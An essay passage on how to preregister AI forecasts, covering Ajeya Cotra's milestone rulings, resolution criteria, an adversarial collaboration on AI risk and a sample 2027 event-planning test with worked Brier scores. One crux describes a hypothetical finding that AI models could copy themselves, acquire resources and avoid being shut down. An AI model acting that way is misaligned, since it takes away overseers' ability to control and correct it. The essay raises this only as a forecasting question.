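Cotra had been ready to count the mathematics paper as done, because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions. Then several people told her that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. She had been thinking mainly about the mathematics, so she decided the prediction had been "beaten in spirit". This ruling counted against her own forecast, which had given the task only a 20% chance. But a forecaster who wanted the opposite ruling could have defended it just as easily by pointing to the word "write".

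The birthday party case was unclear for a different reason. Cotra thought an AI agent might manage it if someone spent more on set-up and computing than a party is worth. In January she had written in a footnote that, in cases of doubt, the AI's budget should be about what a person would charge for the task. By that standard, an AI that needed far more would probably have failed.

She had also said in January that she would rely on knowledgeable friends where a task was hard to test. In August, much of her help came from two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers about the party. Asking for evidence was a better check than asking for a second opinion. Fable at first counted the four-minute video as done, but when she asked for examples, the best were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

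Even the wording of one prediction differs between the two posts. In the January post, as it appears on the Effective Altruism Forum, the *Slay the Spire 2* task mentions "a top player". The version quoted in August adds that this player has been playing for 50 hours, which is a slightly easier standard. The change may be an early clarification. No AI was close to meeting either version, but if one had been, each side could have quoted the version that suited it.

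Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She argued that the 10% needn't rise automatically, because tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI, and because people she respected had told her in January that her forecasts were too optimistic about progress. Both reasons are sensible, but she gave them after seeing the results. If she had written in January how results on the ten tasks would affect the 10%, nobody would have to judge whether her reasons were good enough.

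### The parts of a registration

*The potential of preregistration in psychology* examines 300 studies and finds that psychologists' plans often leave out methodological details. The details missing from AI forecasts are fairly predictable, because the same few have caused most of the arguments since 2023.

A registration should state the claim separately from the measure. The claim is what the forecaster thinks the result would show, and the measure is what someone will count. Scott Alexander's bet on image models fixed only the measure, so people still argued about what his win had shown. If both are in writing, neither side can enlarge or shrink the claim afterwards.

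Resolution criteria should identify the data source precisely enough that two people would record the same number. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a result can depend on the set-up. A good registration specifies the publisher, the set-up, the version of the test and whether a later correction counts. It should also include the starting figure, since an outdated one misled people who forecast AI revenue for 2025.

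Resolution criteria should specify which event has to happen by the deadline. If an AI proves a theorem in December and mathematicians confirm it in March, a December deadline is ambiguous unless the criteria specify whether the proof or the confirmation counts. Any threshold should be a number with a rule for rounding, so that nobody can dispute whether a close result met it.

Human help is hard to limit with a phrase like "mostly autonomous", as the argument about Levent Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof showed. Listing what people may do is easier. They might be allowed to state the problem and restart a crashed computer, but not to suggest a method, choose between drafts or point out an error. Someone should keep every message so that the judge can check what help people gave.

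Resolution criteria should include a compute budget. Without one, a sceptic can dismiss a success as a stunt that cost thousands of dollars per question, and an enthusiast can blame a failure on too little spending. The budget should cover abandoned attempts and extra copies of the model, because otherwise a developer could understate the cost by reporting only the cheapest successful run.

Questions may leak, and answer keys contain mistakes. The registration should name someone to check for both, preferably before seeing which questions the AI got right. A reserve question can replace any bad one the checker finds. Forecasters can then still complain about the test, but they can't decide how thoroughly to look for flaws based on whether they like the score.

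The judge should have no stake in the result and should have to rule by a deadline and publish reasons. The registration also needs a short list of events that would annul it, and nothing outside that list should do so. "If AI companies deliberately slow down" is a poor entry, because people couldn't agree whether OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 counted as a deliberate slowdown. "If a US law in force on 1 July bans training runs above a stated size" is much better.

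### Agreeing beforehand on what would change

Resolution criteria settle whether a prediction came true, but not what anyone should conclude from it. To work that out, each side has to write down how probable the result is if its own view is right, how probable it is if the other view is right, and how its timeline will change depending on whether the result occurs. Bayes' rule then determines the size of the update. Almost no AI forecasts include these numbers.

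In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or an almost permanent collapse by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, had a median estimate of 25%. The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had a median of 0.1%.

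Over eight weeks, the organisers and participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", events that would change somebody's estimate of the risk of catastrophe if they happened, usually by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate how likely each participant should think catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen. Suppose someone puts catastrophe at 20%, the event at 35%, and catastrophe after the event at 28%. If the event doesn't happen, that person's estimate must fall to about 15.7%, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

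The best crux for bringing the two groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. But because the sceptics thought this so unlikely, a typical pair of opponents could expect the answer to narrow their disagreement only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

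Several popular topics were even less informative. US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year to 2030 would not have changed the median person's estimate of the risk in either group. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving new mathematics problems by 2030, compared with the concerned group's 10%. Two people can therefore argue for years about AI's abilities even if neither expects the answer to change their mind about its dangers.

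By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%. The discussions explained little of even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started taking the risk seriously. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

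In other fields, too, scholars in adversarial collaborations have rarely given up their original theories, though they have often come away with a more nuanced understanding of the problem. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) report this in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, based on responses from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 such projects. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a project replied, so the true record may be worse.

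The AI collaboration may still prove useful. Most of its questions resolve in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, and people can then check whether the sceptics change their views as much as they said they would. But the participants appear under aliases, so none of them risks much public embarrassment by not changing their views. Timelines should also be an easier subject than catastrophe by 2100, because a result next year can be better evidence about the next five years than about the next 75.

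### A registration for 2027

The registration below is invented, but someone could run it. It adapts Cotra's example of a wedding, the task she thought AI was furthest from managing, because short- and long-timeline forecasters disagree most about messy work that a computer can't check. It uses office parties, conferences and other work events instead, since few couples would risk their wedding on an experiment.

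| Part | What the forecasters agree |
|---|---|
| Claim | An AI system on public sale can organise an ordinary work event without a human planner. |
| Measure | Successes in 20 real events for 80 to 120 guests, drawn by lot from those that employers volunteer. A success takes place on the agreed day, stays within budget, meets every dietary and access need on the guest list, and is good enough that the judges would have paid a human planner for it. |
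| System | The public model that leads Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 1 February 2027, with standard email, telephone, browser and payment tools. |
| Data source | The messages, contracts, invoices and guest surveys, which the organisers publish without names. |
| Date | The events take place between 1 March and 30 September 2027. The judges publish their verdicts by 31 October. |
| Threshold | At least 15 successes. |
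| Human help | The host may answer questions and sign contracts. If anyone suggests a supplier, corrects a mistake or restarts a stalled task, the event counts as a failure. |
| Compute budget | $3,000 per event, including abandoned attempts. |
| Leaked or faulty items | The organisers keep each brief secret until work on it begins. If a host cancels for reasons unrelated to the planning, the next event on a reserve list of ten takes its place. |
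| Judge | Three professional planners with no money on the result. Each forecaster picks one, and those two pick the third. They also assess 20 events planned by people, without knowing which are which. |
| Annulment | Only if the reserve list runs out or a new law forbids AI systems to make the bookings. If the model refuses the work, that is a failure. |
| Probability on each view | A 90% chance of at least 15 successes if AGI arrives before 2032, and 20% if it arrives later. AGI has the AI Futures Project's strict definition. |

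The organisers choose the system so that the result doesn't depend on whether a company is interested in office parties. The Metaculus question about *Montezuma's Revenge* has that problem. They need 20 events because luck matters too much in a smaller sample. If the events are independent, a system that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99% chance of passing, and one that succeeds half the time has a 2% chance. A system that succeeds 70% of the time would pass about 42% of the time, so 14 or 15 successes wouldn't be very impressive.

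Suppose a short-timeline forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of passing and a long-timeline forecaster gives it 30%. The Brier rule scores a forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AI passes, the first forecaster scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the second (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. If it fails, they score 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.3² = 0.09.

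The rule rewards people for saying what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying so, but 0.20 by exaggerating to 100%. One question still can't show which forecaster is better. If the true chance of a pass were 55%, the two forecasters would tie on average.

The score goes on each forecaster's record, and the update changes the timeline. Both forecasters have accepted that a pass is 90% likely if AGI arrives before 2032 and 20% likely otherwise. An 80% forecast of a pass therefore implies an 86% chance of AGI before 2032, and a 30% forecast implies a 14% chance. We can turn these chances into dates by assuming that AGI before 2032 is equally likely to come at any time from the start of 2028 through the end of 2031, and that later AGI is equally likely at any time in the following 30 years.

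| | Short-timeline forecaster | Long-timeline forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast that AI passes | 80% | 30% |
| Brier score if it passes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Brier score if it fails | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Chance of AGI before 2032, before the test | 86% | 14% |
| The same chance if AI passes | 96% | 43% |
| The same chance if AI fails | 43% | 2% |
| Median date for AGI, before the test | Spring 2030 | Mid-2044 |
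| Median date if AI passes | Early 2030 | Late 2035 |
| Median date if AI fails | Late 2035 | Autumn 2046 |

Either forecaster, if surprised, ends up at late 2035, but only because of the numbers chosen here. The short-timeline forecaster starts at odds of 6 to 1 and the long-timeline forecaster at 1 to 6. A failure divides the odds by 8 and a pass multiplies them by 4.5, so either surprise leads to odds of 3 to 4. The long-timeline forecaster has to move almost nine years after a pass, and the short-timeline forecaster more than five after a failure. If both feel that this is far too much to concede over a test of event planning, 90% and 20% were the wrong numbers, and they should move them closer together before the test. A long-timeline forecaster who thinks event planning has nothing to do with AGI can give the same probability on both views and not move at all, but then can't count a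 failure as evidence for long timelines.

### Where drafting goes wrong

An event can meet the resolution criteria without impressing anyone. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the same question meant different things to their two groups. Someone who fears AI might imagine a model resisting a powerful government, while a sceptic might imagine an innocuous case in which the criteria are "only technically true". One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary wondered whether the crux about AI copying itself might require a model to break into secured computing clusters, which would take a team of human engineers. Before signing, each side could describe the least impressive event that would satisfy the wording. If that event wouldn't lead the other side to revise its view, the two sides need to change the wording.

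An unclear word can also make a good forecasting record look much worse. Suppose nine of Cotra's ten tasks turn out the way she thought more likely, each with a Brier score of 0.04. If the mathematics paper counts as a failure for AI, her average is also 0.04. If it counts as a success, that task scores 0.64 and her average rises to 0.10.

Judges with a stake in the answer are a problem even when they are honest, because the other side may not believe them. One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether researchers would find a theoretical solution to the problem of making advanced AI do what people want, as decided by experts the concerned group would choose. If those experts said yes, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 2%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs. The sceptics may have had other reasons, since their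 estimates were already tiny, but a panel chosen by their opponents was unlikely to persuade them.

Annulling questions can make a forecaster look more accurate. Someone who gives 80% to ten events, seven of which happen, has an average score of 0.22. If the judge annuls two of the three misses as ambiguous, the average improves to 0.115. The forecaster also has the most reason to call the misses ambiguous. Anyone who publishes a score should say how many questions were annulled and what the score would have been if all of them had counted as misses.

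People often count related benchmarks as separate evidence. For example, AI might have a 0.8 chance of beating each of three benchmarks if timelines are short and a 0.3 chance if they are long. If the results are independent and AI beats all three, someone who started at 50% should go to 95% for short timelines. If one improvement in training would be enough to beat all of them, the second and third successes add no evidence, and the right figure is 73%, the same as after one success. The answer is usually in between, and forecasters can find it by estimating the chance that AI beats all three under each timeline. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants for such joint estimates, so they can't say how much several surprises at once would change anyone's forecast.

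A forecaster can also register many predictions and mention only the ones that came true. The strict parapsychology registry makes this harder by keeping every accepted plan public. Readers could see that eight confirmatory studies had no results yet and five had stopped early. AI forecasters could similarly use a single numbered list that someone else maintains, so that readers could spot a missing result without searching old posts.

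Some positions are too vague to score. Critics sometimes supply the missing criteria, as Redwood Research did for Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI". This helps if they do it before the deadline and ask the forecaster to agree. If the forecaster doesn't reply, it is fairest to record the prediction as unscored. Marking it wrong would punish the forecaster for a claim they may not have made, but they also shouldn't get credit if later events seem to support the prediction.

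### Whether precise criteria miss the point

Many people who refuse to register predictions sincerely think that whatever can be written down precisely will be a poor substitute for what they care about. They have a good case, since Matthew Barnett's seven thresholds were mostly precise and several turned out to measure very little. Cotra also points out that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI, so registered predictions will tend to make AI look more capable than it is.

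Researchers who study consciousness have met the same difficulty. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* reports on an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between rival theories. The organisers wanted every theory to yield a prediction for each experiment, but the theories were meant to explain different things, so some experiments risked testing only side issues. When an experiment didn't directly address a theory, the theory's supporters had to add auxiliary assumptions to get a prediction, and then had little confidence in it. They could easily have blamed a disappointing result on those assumptions.

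Forecasters can reduce the problem by registering several imperfect measures together, with different faults, so that no single excuse would cover them all. For 2027 they might use the 20 work events, a randomized trial of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers, and a set of unpublished mathematics problems. The events are realistic but few. Programmers may refuse to work without AI, which would spoil the trial. The mathematics problems are hard to leak, but solving them is weak evidence that an AI can do office work.

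The forecasters should agree on what each combination of results means, or the loser may later decide that only one of the measures mattered. This table gives an example for someone who starts with even odds. The probabilities account for success on one measure making success on the others more likely.

| Measures on which AI succeeds | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if timelines are long | Chance of short timelines afterwards |
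|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 45% | 8% | 85% |
| Two | 30% | 17% | 64% |
| One | 15% | 30% | 33% |
| None | 10% | 45% | 18% |

A mixed result changes this person's view much less than three results that agree, as it should. But three measures are no better than one if they share a fault. For example, three tests whose answers a computer can check would give us almost no evidence about the work that Gary Marcus expects to be hard for AI.

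One of the measures can be whether particular people change their opinions. In the adversarial collaboration, the most informative question for each group, among those due by 2030, was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the concerned group, the test was whether at least three of five named researchers would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. Such a question is easy to score, and the answer can reflect developments that nobody thought to measure. Forecasters on both sides could each name five people, ask them now for a median date for AGI, and ask again at the end of 2027. The answers would be more useful if each list included at least two people from the other camp.
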